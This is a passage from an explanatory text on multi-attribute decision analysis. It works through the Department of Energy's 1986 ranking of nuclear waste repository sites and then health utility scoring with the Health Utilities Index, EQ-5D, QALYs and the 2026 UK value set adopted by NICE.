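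Three of the five nominated sites were in salt deposits: Davis Canyon in Utah, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Richton Dome in Mississippi. Yucca Mountain in Nevada is made of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and the Hanford site in Washington State lies on basalt, which is hardened lava.

The Department of Energy had already ranked the sites once, in its draft assessments of December 1984, by combining scores in three simple ways. The assessments drew more than 20,000 comments. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) summarises the complaints about the methods. Two of the methods, averaging and comparing sites in pairs, were criticised for having no firm basis in theory. The third, a weighted sum, does have a firm basis, but the complaint was that the department had not followed the accepted procedure for building it. The department therefore started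 again with a full multi-attribute analysis.

This time the department kept facts and preferences apart. Six panels of specialists estimated what a repository would do at each site, while four senior managers from the department's waste office supplied the trade-offs. Neither group saw the other's work until the analysts had combined the two, so neither could easily steer the result towards a favourite site.

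### Natural, proxy and constructed scales

The analysis had 16 attributes. Fourteen covered the 80 years or so before the repository closed, and eight of those were numbers of deaths. The specialists counted deaths at the repository separately from deaths in transporting the waste, workers separately from the public, and cancers from radiation separately from other deaths, nearly all of them accidents. The other six of the fourteen were the costs of the repository and of transport, and damage to scenery, to historical and cultural sites, to wildlife, and to nearby communities.

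Deaths and dollars are natural scales because they are in general use and everyone interprets them the same way. Deaths would also have been the natural scale for the period after closure, but nobody can say how many people will live near Hanford in 10,000 years, or what they will eat and drink. The specialists instead estimated how much radioactive material would escape, as a multiple of the limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This scale is a proxy (the department called it a "surrogate") because it measures something that leads to the outcome people care about. The specialists used it for two attributes, one covering the first 10,000 years and the other the next 90,000.

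A proxy is useful only to the extent that it tracks the real outcome. The department's proxy treated a leak near a river and the same leak under a desert as equal, though the first could do far more harm. The department acknowledged that differences of this kind might be drastic.

The four remaining attributes had neither a natural unit nor an obvious proxy, so the specialists constructed scales for them. The scale for historical and cultural sites had six levels. The managers then judged how bad each level was as a percentage of the worst level.

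| Level | Effect on historical and cultural sites | Percentage of worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant site affected | 0 |
| 1 | One major or five minor sites affected, but the harm is slight or can be mitigated | 12 |
| 2 | Two major or ten minor sites affected, but the harm is slight or can be mitigated | 23 |
| 3 | Two major or ten minor sites seriously harmed, without adequate mitigation | 56 |
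| 4 | Three major or 15 minor sites seriously harmed, without adequate mitigation | 78 |
| 5 | Four major or 20 minor sites seriously harmed, without adequate mitigation | 100 |

A major site either met the standard for the National Register of Historic Places, such as a Civil War battlefield, or was a religious site that an Indian group valued highly, such as a burial ground. A miner's cabin of only local interest was a minor site. An outsider could use these definitions to check a panel's ratings, which would not be possible with a scale from "low" to "high".

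Levels 2 and 3 involve the same number of sites, but the step between them is the largest on the scale because the damage at level 3 is serious and permanent. The wording of the levels also contains a trade-off, since it makes one burial ground equivalent to five miners' cabins. Technical specialists wrote the scale, although their job was supposed to be estimating effects. Separating facts from preferences is harder with a constructed scale than with a natural one, because whoever writes the levels decides which harms count as equal.

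### Pricing out the effects at Richton Dome

The managers stated their trade-offs in money, a technique known as pricing out. For each attribute, they judged how much extra repository cost would be as bad as one more unit of harm. The figure was $1 million for the death of a worker and $4 million for the death of a member of the public. For the constructed scales, they priced the whole range from no harm to the worst level: $500 million for communities, $100 million for scenery, $30 million for wildlife and $20 million for historical and cultural sites.

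These prices are swing weights in another form. The $20 million, for instance, is the price of going from level 0 to level 5 on the scale above. A critic can dispute a price without knowing any decision theory, which is harder with a set of weights that sum to 1. Someone who thinks preventing the ruin of four burial grounds is worth more than $20 million can see which number to challenge.

Once every effect has a price, the analysis needs only multiplication and addition. The figures for Richton Dome are as follows.

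| Attribute | Estimate | Price per unit ($m) | Equivalent cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository workers, radiation deaths | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Repository workers, other deaths | 27 | 1 | 27.0 |
| Public near repository, radiation deaths | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Public near repository, other deaths | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Transport workers, radiation deaths | 0.52 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transport workers, other deaths | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
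| Public, radiation deaths from transport | 2.4 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Public, other deaths from transport | 5.3 | 4 | 21.2 |
| Scenery | 33% of worst | 1 | 33.0 |
| Historical and cultural sites | 6% of worst | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wildlife | 15% of worst | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Communities | 20% of worst | 5 | 100.0 |
| Repository cost | $9,000m | 1 | 9,000 |
| Transport cost | $970m | 1 | 970 |
| **Total** | | | **10,173** |

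The specialists expected about 39 deaths, most of them workers killed in accidents in what is essentially a large mine. These deaths account for $64 million, or 0.6 percent of the total, which is less than the disruption of small towns by an influx of workers accounts for.

Adding the rows is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent. In its 1985 plan, the Department of Energy said it would check this by questioning the managers, and would redefine the attributes or use a more complex formula if the check failed. For example, an analyst might ask how much the department should spend to prevent one traffic death if the repository were invisible from the nearest national park, and then how much if it ruined the view. The two answers should match if the attributes are preferentially independent.

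The managers' answers supported the additive form. They also supported using the difference between two sites' totals to measure how much better one site was than the other, which requires the extra condition that Smith and Dyer discuss. These answers reflected the views of only four officials from one office. People in Utah or Mississippi might have had different trade-offs, or trade-offs that were not independent.

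### Why cost decided the order

The same calculation for all five sites gave this ranking for the period before closure, in millions of dollars.

| Site | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
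| Hanford | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

The sites rank in the same order as they would on cost alone. The best and worst sites differ by $5,450 million in cost, but by only $158 million in everything else combined. Without the costs, Hanford would come first, followed by Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith.

The differences in cost come mostly from the rock. At Hanford, miners would have had to blast hard basalt 3,300 feet down, in hot and humid air, and then spend 34 years refilling the tunnels. At Yucca Mountain, the repository would have been 1,200 feet down, above the water table, and the tunnels would have needed no refilling. The sites were more alike in other respects because the department's earlier rounds of screening had removed places that did badly on safety or the environment, but had not considered cost.

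This result was awkward because the department's own siting guidelines put cost among the least important considerations before closure. The department had asked the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management to review the method, and in April 1986 the board predicted that costs would have "a major, if not controlling, effect" on the ranking before closure. The board concluded that the method was mainly useful to "illuminate the factors involved in a decision, rather than to make the decision".

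But a rule that safety matters more than cost cannot settle a comparison by itself, because a weight has meaning only for a given range of outcomes. The specialists expected about 32 more deaths before closure at Hanford, the most dangerous site, than at Richton Dome, the safest. The two sites' costs differ by $4.4 billion. Someone can care far more about a death than about a million dollars and still find that a $4.4 billion difference outweighs 32 deaths. That conflict doesn't arise here, since Hanford is also the more expensive site.

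### Changing the prices and the estimates

To test the ranking, the analysts multiplied the price of every death by 5 in one case and by 25 in another. The overall ranking stayed the same in both, even though the higher multiple priced the death of a member of the public at $100 million. At the original prices, Yucca Mountain's expected deaths cost only $19 million more than Richton Dome's, because more of them are among the public. The department would have had to raise those prices about 60-fold, to about $250 million for a member of the public, for Richton Dome to rank first.

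The ranking also stayed the same when the analysts changed the relative weights of workers' and public deaths, doubled the weight of harm to communities, or replaced the expected effects on communities with the best or worst the specialists thought likely. Nor did it change when they tried different attitudes to risk. In the original model, an even chance of 350 deaths or none is as bad as 175 deaths for certain. In one test they made it as bad as 250 certain deaths, as it might be for someone who especially dreads a disaster, and in another only as bad as 100.

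Uncertainty about costs could have changed the ranking. The cost estimates for the repository itself had a margin of error of 35 percent either way. If Hanford's repository cost were at the bottom of its range while the other sites stayed at their central estimates, Hanford's total would drop to $9,977 million, and it would move from last place to second. The department thought this unlikely, since whatever made one repository cheaper would probably make the others cheaper too. That is reasonable for errors in the price of labour or steel, but less so for errors about the rock at a particular site, where nobody had yet tunnelled.

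The analysts did not discount future spending in the main calculation, even though some of the money would be spent decades later. A discount rate of 3 percent shrinks the gap between the repository costs of Yucca Mountain and Hanford from $5.4 billion to $2.1 billion, but again leaves the ranking of the five sites unchanged.

A different set of judges produced a different order. Weiner and Quiggle's *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting* kept the department's estimates of each site's performance but used the preferences of 15 environmental studies students. Richton Dome came first with 71.3 points out of 100, followed by Deaf Smith (70.3), Yucca Mountain (68.0), Hanford (57.7) and Davis Canyon (55.8). Cost mattered much less to the students than to the managers, and some students could not imagine any maximum cost.

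Weiner and Quiggle concluded that the result depends strongly on whose preferences go into the model, and that members of the public or other interested groups should help supply them. The experiment was small, with only three students drawing the curve for each attribute, and a person who cannot name a maximum cost has not really made a trade-off. Strikingly little changed for the decision the department faced, though, since the students and the managers had the same top three sites, in a different order. Psychologists later used the same sites in a laboratory comparison of weighting methods.

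### A hundred thousand years of safety

The ranking does not yet cover what happens after the repository is sealed, which the guidelines made the primary consideration. To estimate leaks so far ahead, the specialists wrote descriptions of imaginary sites, from poor to excellent, and agreed how much each would release. They then scored each real site from 0 to 10 by comparing it with these descriptions. For the first 10,000 years, a score of 2 meant releases equal to the EPA limit, and each further two points meant a tenfold reduction, so a 10 meant one ten-thousandth of the limit.

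They repeated this for other possible futures, including an undetected fault, a volcanic eruption at Yucca Mountain and people accidentally drilling into the salt. Panel members scored each case by secret ballot, discussed the results, and repeated the exercise two weeks later. If nothing unexpected happened, Richton Dome and Davis Canyon both scored 10 for each period. Hanford scored 8 for the first 10,000 years and 7 for the rest.

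The value function shrank a gap of two or three points out of ten to almost nothing, because the managers judged that harm was proportional to the amount released, not to the score. Cutting releases from the EPA limit to a hundredth of it therefore achieves 99 percent of the possible benefit, and cutting them further to a ten-thousandth adds less than one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (releases at the limit) to 100 (no releases), Richton Dome and Davis Canyon had values of 99.99, Deaf Smith and Yucca Mountain 99.98, and Hanford 99.76.

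The managers also had to weigh the first 10,000 years against the next 90,000. They compared two imaginary sites. The first leaked almost nothing in the early period and then 100 times the limit in the later one. The second leaked ten times the limit in the early period and almost nothing afterwards. Some thought the first site was better, because regulations concentrate on the first 10,000 years. The second could also be considered better, because it leaked only a tenth as much in total. They settled on treating the two sites as equal, partly because the yearly rates of leakage were similar. That gave weights of 0.526 for the early period and 0.474 for the later one. Although the weights are nearly equal, a leak after the year 10,000 counts only about a tenth as much as the same leak before it, because the scale for the later period covers nine times the release. The ranking stayed the same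 when the analysts ignored late leaks altogether and when they counted them the same as early ones.

The EPA estimated that a repository of this size leaking at the limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths in 10,000 years. If deaths are proportional to releases, the expected releases over the full 100,000 years would cause about 24 deaths at Hanford, two or three at Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith, and fewer than one at the other two sites. Even valuing all these deaths equally, at the $4 million used for public deaths before closure, would add only about $93 million to Hanford's disadvantage against Richton Dome.

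To produce an overall ranking, the analysts combined the scores for the periods before and after closure:

overall score = k × (score after closure) + (1 − k) × (score before closure).

The scores before closure ranged over 27 points, from 48.5 for Hanford to 75.7 for Yucca Mountain, while the scores after closure differed by less than a quarter of a point. Yucca Mountain kept its lead until the weight k reached about 0.998. The department calculated that even a weight of 0.99 meant accepting 372 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Long-term safety had little influence on the ranking at any plausible weight, because the specialists thought all five sites extremely safe.

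The ranking was therefore no more reliable than that opinion. The analysts also ran the model with low scores for every site and high probabilities of faults, eruptions and other disruptions. Under these assumptions, Yucca Mountain lost first place once a death after closure counted for more than a death before it, and fell behind all three salt sites once a later death counted for about twice as much. The Department of Energy described its overall ranking as stable except under the most extreme combinations of assumptions and weights. Assuming that everything is worse than expected at once is extreme, but counting a later death double is hardly so under guidelines that put safety after closure first.

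The department also conceded that human error, or a leak path nobody had thought of, could matter more than the small differences it had calculated. Varying the model's numbers would not reveal such a flaw, and much of the reason for sinking the shafts was to find one.

### Choosing three sites

The overall ranking put Yucca Mountain first, Richton Dome second, Deaf Smith third and Hanford last. In May 1986 the Secretary of Energy recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, leaving out Richton Dome.

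The official argument for departing from the ranking was diversity. Under the guidelines, the department had to consider, as far as practicable, a variety of rock types and underground water systems, because similar sites might share a flaw. All five sites lay in different water systems, so only rock type mattered for diversity. Two of the top three were in salt, and the department would lose both if salt turned out to be unsuitable for some general reason.

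Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each type of rock has a 20 percent chance of proving unsuitable, independently of the others, and that every site in an unsuitable rock fails. If the department studies Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith, it has a 4 percent chance of ending up with no site. Deaf Smith doesn't reduce that risk, because it fails whenever Richton Dome does. Replacing it with Hanford cuts the risk to 0.8 percent. Hanford's high cost hardly matters, because the department would build there only if both tuff and salt had failed and Hanford had not, which happens in 3.2 percent of cases.

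If the sites instead fail independently, either set of three has a 0.8 percent chance of failing completely, and Deaf Smith is the better third choice because its total is $3.7 billion lower. Whether Hanford belonged in the set therefore depended on how likely the salt sites were to fail together. The analysts could not settle this by ranking sites individually, however carefully they set the weights, because a fallback's value depends on the other sites in the set.

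The department knew this, comparing the decision to choosing a portfolio of investments, and said from the start that the ranking would not be the sole basis for the recommendation. It declined to score combinations of sites because, it said, that analysis would be longer, more difficult and of a kind people rarely use. But there are only ten ways to choose three sites from five, and only three of those include all three kinds of rock. The hard part would have been estimating the chance that sites shared a flaw, and the specialists had already estimated probabilities for eruptions and earthquakes thousands of years ahead. Keeney published an analysis of the possible portfolios in 1987, after the recommendation.

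Diversity does not explain the whole choice either. It requires Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one site in salt, but the highest-ranked salt site was Richton Dome, not Deaf Smith. In the invented example, the department would build at the salt site 16 percent of the time. Since Deaf Smith's total is $640 million higher than Richton Dome's, choosing it costs the equivalent of about $100 million on average. Treating salt domes and layered salt as separate rock types would not explain the choice, because the original top three would then already be diverse.

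One test in the analysis yields exactly the three recommended sites. When the analysts assumed that every site cost the same, the top three were Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, provided that k was below about 0.57. The match does not prove that the Secretary reasoned this way, and doing so would be an odd way to follow guidelines that put safety first. Hanford ranked last on safety after closure, on radiation deaths before closure and on health and safety overall. With cost set aside, it did well only because a repository there would do less damage to scenery and nearby communities.

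The ranking showed which single site looked best, and a good set of three can include the site that came last, so the departure from the ranking is not evidence that the model failed. The fault lay in how the department used the model. It assigned dollar values to scenery and miners' cabins but left out the chance that the chosen sites would share a flaw, even though the choice of Hanford depended on it. A critic could dispute the $4 million for a death and recalculate the ranking, but had no comparable figure to dispute for the value of diversity.

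Congress ended the comparison in December 1987, when it amended the Nuclear Waste Policy Act so that the department would study only Yucca Mountain. Weiner and Quiggle note that no methodical analysis supported this decision, which apparently rested on a single attribute, political feasibility. Now that only one site would be studied, a ranking of individual sites was close to the right tool, and Yucca Mountain had ranked first. But the ranking was based on the assumption that a site would prove usable, and no other site was being studied in case Yucca Mountain did not.

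## Turning states of health into one number: the Health Utilities Index and EQ-5D

The US Department of Energy estimated the deaths each nuclear waste site might cause and put a price on each one. Most medical treatment changes how well people live rather than whether they die. A health service choosing between hip replacements and a drug for depression therefore needs a scale that covers pain, walking and mood as well as death. Health economists use a scale on which full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. Multiplying a state's score by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years in a state that scores 0.5.

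Two widely used questionnaires produce such scores. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, from Canada, has eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. EQ-5D, from the international research group EuroQol, has five: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients tick the level that describes their health on each attribute, and a formula converts their answers into a score. The formula comes from surveys in which members of the public judged how bad various states of health would be.

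### Gambles with death and years of life

The models for the Brisbane hospital and the waste sites used value functions, which are enough to rank outcomes that are certain, as Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. Suppose a woman who walks with a stick gives walking freely a value of 1, her stick 0.5 and a wheelchair 0. Giving the stick 0.8 instead would keep the three outcomes in the same order, but it would change how the stick compares with an operation that offers a 70 percent chance of walking freely and a 30 percent chance of a wheelchair. The operation's expected score is 0.7, so it ranks above the stick at 0.5 but below it at 0.8. Deciding whether she should have the operation requires a utility function, which includes her attitude to risk.

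The standard gamble measures utility directly. An interviewer asks someone to imagine a choice between living with an illness for the rest of their life and taking a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them at once. The interviewer varies the treatment's chance of success until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 80 percent, and full health is scored as 1 and death as 0, the illness has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8. This calculation is justified by expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. For anyone whose preferences follow the theory's rules, each outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble.

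Many people find probabilities of death hard to think about, so EQ-5D researchers use the time trade-off instead. The interviewer asks people to choose between ten years with the illness and a shorter time in full health, each followed by death. If someone finds seven healthy years as good as ten years with the illness, the illness scores 7/10, or 0.7.

The two methods can give different scores for the same person and the same illness. A standard gamble score partly reflects how much the person dislikes risk. A time trade-off involves no risk, so strictly it measures value rather than utility, though health economists call both results utilities. A time trade-off score also depends on how much weight the person gives to later years. Suppose she judges seven healthy years to be as good as ten years with the illness, which gives a score of 0.7. If she discounts each later year by 5 percent,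 the three years she gives up are the ones she values least, and her true score is about 0.75.

### Why some states score below zero

Some people would rather die than live in certain states of health, such as being confined to bed in constant extreme pain. Death is scored 0, so the scale needs negative values for these states.

To value a state that a person considers worse than death, the interviewer can swap death and that state in the standard gamble. The person then chooses between certain death and a treatment that either restores full health or leaves them in the state. If they find the two options equally good when the chance of full health is 25 percent, then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × u = 0, and the state has a utility u of −0.33.

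The ordinary time trade-off cannot score a state worse than death, because no number of healthy years is low enough to match ten years in that state. For these states, the current method, the composite time trade-off, adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If someone finds this twenty-year life exactly as good as six healthy years followed by death, then 10 + 10u = 6, and the state's score, u, is −0.4. The lowest possible score is −1, for a person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones.

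British researchers used a different question in 1993. They asked how many of ten years a person would have to spend in the state, with the rest in full health, for the ten years to be no better than immediate death. An answer of four years means that 4u + 6 = 0, so the score u is −1.5. Answers of a few months gave scores as low as −39, and a handful of these could have dominated an average. The researchers therefore rescaled the negative scores to lie between 0 and −1, which turned −1.5 into −0.6. A rescaled score of −0.6 does not have the meaning in years that 0.6 has. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) lists this mismatch among the criticisms of the older British scores.

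### When health problems multiply

The Health Utilities Index has eight attributes, whose levels can be combined in 972,000 ways, and nobody could answer such questions for every combination. A formula that builds the score from one attribute at a time needs an assumption about how the attributes interact, and the weakest convenient one is utility independence. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Suppose a woman in no pain would accept an operation on her legs only if it had at least a 70 percent chance of success. If walking is utility independent of pain, she would require the same chance if she were in severe pain. Preferential independence, the condition behind the additive model, concerns trade-offs between outcomes that are certain rather than gambles.

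For two attributes, the formula takes a few lines to derive. Let u₁ be the utility of walking and u₂ the utility of freedom from pain, each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The overall utility U is 0 when both attributes are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. Let k₁ be the overall utility of perfect walking with the worst pain, and let k₂ be the overall utility of no pain with the worst walking.

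If preferences among gambles on walking are the same at every level of pain, the utility curve for walking always has the same shape, and pain can change only its starting point and its height:

U = a + b × u₁, where a and b depend only on pain.

When walking is at its worst, u₁ is 0 and U equals a. Pain is also utility independent of walking, so this runs along pain's own curve from 0 up to k₂, which makes a = k₂u₂. When walking is perfect, U equals a + b and runs along the same curve from k₁ up to 1, so a + b = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. Subtracting gives b = k₁ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₂, and therefore

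U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term vanishes and the model is additive. If not, let k = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). Multiplying both sides by k and adding 1 gives

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂).

With more attributes, the right-hand side has one bracket for each:

1 + kU = product of all the (1 + kkᵢuᵢ).

Suppose that curing only the walking problem takes a patient from 0 to 0.3, and curing only the pain takes her from 0 to 0.5. Then k = (1 − 0.3 − 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.5), or 1.33. As a check, when both attributes are at their best, the left side of the equation is 1 + k = 2.33 and the right side is 1.4 × 1.67, also 2.33. This shortcut doesn't work with three or more attributes, so an analyst uses a computer to solve for k in the equation with every attribute at its best.

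A positive k means the attributes are complements, so each is worth more when the other is good. In the example, restoring the patient's walking gains 0.3 if she stays in pain but 0.5 if the pain has gone. She would also rather toss a coin for both cures or neither than toss it to decide which one she gets, because the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.4. A negative k means the reverse. If one cure alone took her to 0.7 and the other alone to 0.6, k would be −0.71. The second cure would then add less than the first, and she would prefer the toss that guarantees her one of them.

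Keeney proved the general result in 1974, and his 1976 book with Raiffa turned it into a practical method. The formula needs one curve and one constant per attribute, and k follows from the constants, but the same k applies to every interaction. A more flexible version lets each group of attributes interact in its own way, but the number of constants doubles with each attribute added. A 1965 study of the safety of aircraft landings needed eight constants for three attributes, and the Health Utilities Index would need 256.

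A study of Mexico City's airports was one of the first uses of the method for a major public decision. In 1971 the Mexican Ministry of Public Works had to recommend how to develop the city's airport facilities for the rest of the century. Keeney (1973), in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*, describes a model with six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and the disruption of people's lives. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville worked on it with the ministry. They estimated probabilities for the effects of each strategy and interviewed the country's director of airports to obtain a utility function, so that they could compare the strategies by expected utility. A second model added political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change plans later. According to Keeney, the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations to the President, but its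 effect on the final decision is unclear.

### A patient with a bad hip on the Health Utilities Index

Feeny, Furlong, Torrance and colleagues published the Mark 3 formula in 2002, in *Multiattribute and Single-Attribute Utility Functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 System*. Each level of each attribute has a multiplier, which is 1 for normal function and lower for worse levels. The score is

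1.371 × (product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371.

Consider a man waiting for a hip replacement.

| Attribute | His level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Sees well with glasses | 0.98 |
| Hearing | Normal | 1 |
| Speech | Normal | 1 |
| Walking | Gets around the neighbourhood with a stick | 0.86 |
| Use of the hands | Normal | 1 |
| Emotion | Somewhat happy | 0.95 |
| Thinking | Normal | 1 |
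| Pain | Moderate, prevents a few activities | 0.90 |

The product is 0.721, so his score is 1.371 × 0.721 − 0.371, or 0.62. If every attribute were at its worst level, the product would be 0.009 and the score −0.36.

This is the multiplicative model in another form. Dividing the product of the multipliers by its lowest possible value, 0.009, gives 1 + kU, with U measured on a scale where the worst state is 0 and k over 100. Because k is strongly positive, each extra problem lowers the score by less than it would on its own. Severe pain lowers the score of an otherwise healthy person by 0.62, but lowers the score of someone who is blind by only 0.38.

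The multipliers come from interviews with 504 randomly chosen residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 16 or over. About half helped to build the formula. They rated states of health on a drawing of a thermometer, which gives values, and answered standard gambles for a few of those states, which give utilities. The researchers used the states with both kinds of answer to convert the remaining values into utilities. The other half judged 73 complete states directly, to test the formula. Their average scores agreed well with its predictions, with a correlation of 0.88 on a measure that penalises differences in level as well as in order. This supports the multiplicative form for average preferences in one Canadian city, but individuals may still violate utility independence in ways that cancel out in the average.

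### The same patient on EQ-5D

EuroQol's researchers collected scores for a sample of health states, then used regression, a statistical method for fitting a formula to data, to predict scores for the rest. They did this instead of assuming utility independence and deriving a formula from it. Economists call the resulting scores a value set, and each country usually has its own.

The original EQ-5D has three levels per attribute (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which makes 243 states. In the 1993 British survey, a representative sample of about 3,000 adults valued 42 of these states by time trade-off. Paul Dolan's 1997 regression on their answers deducts an amount for each attribute's level, 0.081 for any departure from full health, and a further 0.269 if at least one attribute is at its extreme level.

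The man with the bad hip has some problems with walking and usual activities and is in moderate pain, but he can wash and dress himself and is not anxious or depressed.

| Reason for deduction | Moderate pain | Extreme pain |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from full health | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Some problems with walking | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Pain | 0.123 | 0.386 |
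| At least one extreme problem | 0 | 0.269 |
| **Score (1 minus the deductions)** | **0.691** | **0.159** |

If his pain gets worse by one level, his score falls by 0.53, about half of which is the extra deduction of 0.269. That deduction applies only once, so if he then becomes extremely anxious, his score falls by another 0.236. With moderate pain, the same anxiety would have lowered it by 0.505. As in the Health Utilities Index, a second serious problem therefore lowers the score less than the first, even though the formula looks like a sum.

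The extra deduction applies to 211 of the 243 health states, and all but one of those 211 score below 0.5 (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*). There is another gap at the top of the scale, where no state scores between 0.883 and 1, so even the mildest problem the EQ-5D-3L can describe lowers a patient's score by more than a tenth of the value of full health.

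### A new British value set in 2026

In 2009, EuroQol released a version with five levels per attribute, which allows 3,125 states and distinguishes slight problems from moderate ones. Britain then took 17 years to settle on scores for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, made the choice that mattered most.

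The first attempt, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), covered only England. In it, 996 randomly selected adults each completed ten time trade-offs and seven simpler choices between two states, and a single regression combined both kinds of answer. NICE refused to use the result after an independent review and four experts raised concerns about the quality of the data and the modelling. Cheng and colleagues note that these criticisms are still disputed. Meanwhile, NICE had analysts convert patients' five-level answers into scores from the 1993 survey.

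Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report the replacement in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Their team interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults from the four UK nations, 92 percent by video call. The interviews used the composite time trade-off and covered 102 health states. The team excluded answers that participants flagged as ones they would reconsider, and a separate group checked data quality throughout. The team then fitted a Tobit regression, which accounts for answers that cluster at the bottom of the scale because the question does not allow lower values.

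The worst possible state scores −0.567, close to the old −0.594, but most states in between now score higher. Biz and colleagues calculate that the average across all states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. OHE, a health economics research organisation, reports in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for more, and mobility and self-care for less, while pain still counts for most. Public attitudes to mental health may have shifted in thirty years, but OHE points out that the questionnaire and the interview method changed too, so the difference between the value sets doesn't measure changed preferences alone.

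NICE now uses the new scores. It consulted on them in April 2026. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that NICE confirmed the change in an interim methods statement on 27 August. From that date, companies have to use the five-level questionnaire and the new value set in the standard analyses they submit for adult treatments. In its consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE proposed to apply the change only to evaluations that began after it took effect, and not to reopen earlier decisions because of the change alone.

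### From a score to a quality-adjusted life year

The scores let a hospital compare a slower recovery with other losses. Suppose recovery takes seven days longer under one surgical plan than another, and patients score 0.3 lower during recovery than afterwards. Each patient on the slower plan loses 0.3 × 7/365, or about 0.006 of a QALY. If the faster plan costs £100 more per patient, the hospital pays about £17,000 for each QALY it gains. NICE uses this ratio of extra cost to extra QALYs to judge whether a treatment is good value.

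The calculation implies that a week's delay for 174 patients is as bad as the loss of one healthy year for one person. People in the surveys chose between possible lives for themselves, most lasting ten years or more, and were never asked to make a comparison like that. Multiplying by seven days assumes that a state is equally bad per day however long it lasts, although someone might easily tolerate a week of pain that would be unbearable for a decade. The calculation could also understate the harm of a week's delay, for example if the first week in a new state is the most frightening.

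The QALY combines length and quality of life, so changing the scores shifts the balance between treatments that extend life and treatments that improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illness scored 0.60 on the old scale and scores 0.68 on the new one, while a milder form rises from 0.80 to 0.83. A drug that gives patients one more year with the illness now gains 0.68 QALYs instead of 0.60. A drug that turns the illness into its milder form for a year gains 0.15 instead of 0.20, so its cost per QALY rises by a third.

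Biz and colleagues found this pattern when they reran the companies' economic models from 39 past NICE decisions with the new scores. In all 17 decisions on cancer drugs, the QALY gain rose, and the median cost per QALY fell by 12 percent. In all 11 decisions on drugs that did not extend life and treated other conditions, such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, the gain fell, and the median cost per QALY rose by 59 percent. Results were mixed for the remaining 11 drugs, which both extended and improved life.

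NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and says it will draw attention to the flexibility its committees already have. Lamb, writing for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that the association's analysis of 71 appraisals showed a similar split and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The industry has an obvious interest in the matter, but its findings here agree with the study that NICE commissioned. An effect of 59 percent is large enough to reverse a funding decision, and it comes entirely from how people value states of health.

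### Whose preferences count

NICE wants the scores to reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the public. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. One objection is that most of the people interviewed have never been in the health states they are valuing.

Sometimes the choice of judges makes little difference. Keeney describes an early study of treatments for cleft lip and palate, in which Jeffrey Krischer obtained utility functions over four attributes (cost, speech, hearing and appearance) from 89 clinicians and 30 parents of affected children. The two groups had broadly similar preferences. But the parents were judging on behalf of their children, so the study did not compare either group with the patients.

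An average can also misrepresent individual preferences. Someone who cares far more about pain than about mobility gets the same score as someone in the same state of health with the opposite view. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, used an online survey to build a personal EQ-5D value set for each of 874 people. A personal set would suit a patient choosing between two treatments. A national health service has a reason to keep a single set, since differences in preferences could otherwise give two people with the same illness different claims to the same drug.

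OHE raises a different problem. Interviewers ask people about their own health, but the scores are used to help decide how a health service divides its money among many patients. When researchers ask people directly about that decision, many would give priority to improving the quality of life of patients near death over extending their lives. The new value set tends to favour extending their lives. NICE treats the two questions separately. It uses the value set to measure how much health a treatment produces, then applies a separate rule that multiplies the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough. This is reasonable if the multipliers match what the public wants, but OHE's research suggests that they do not.

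### People who have adapted to an illness

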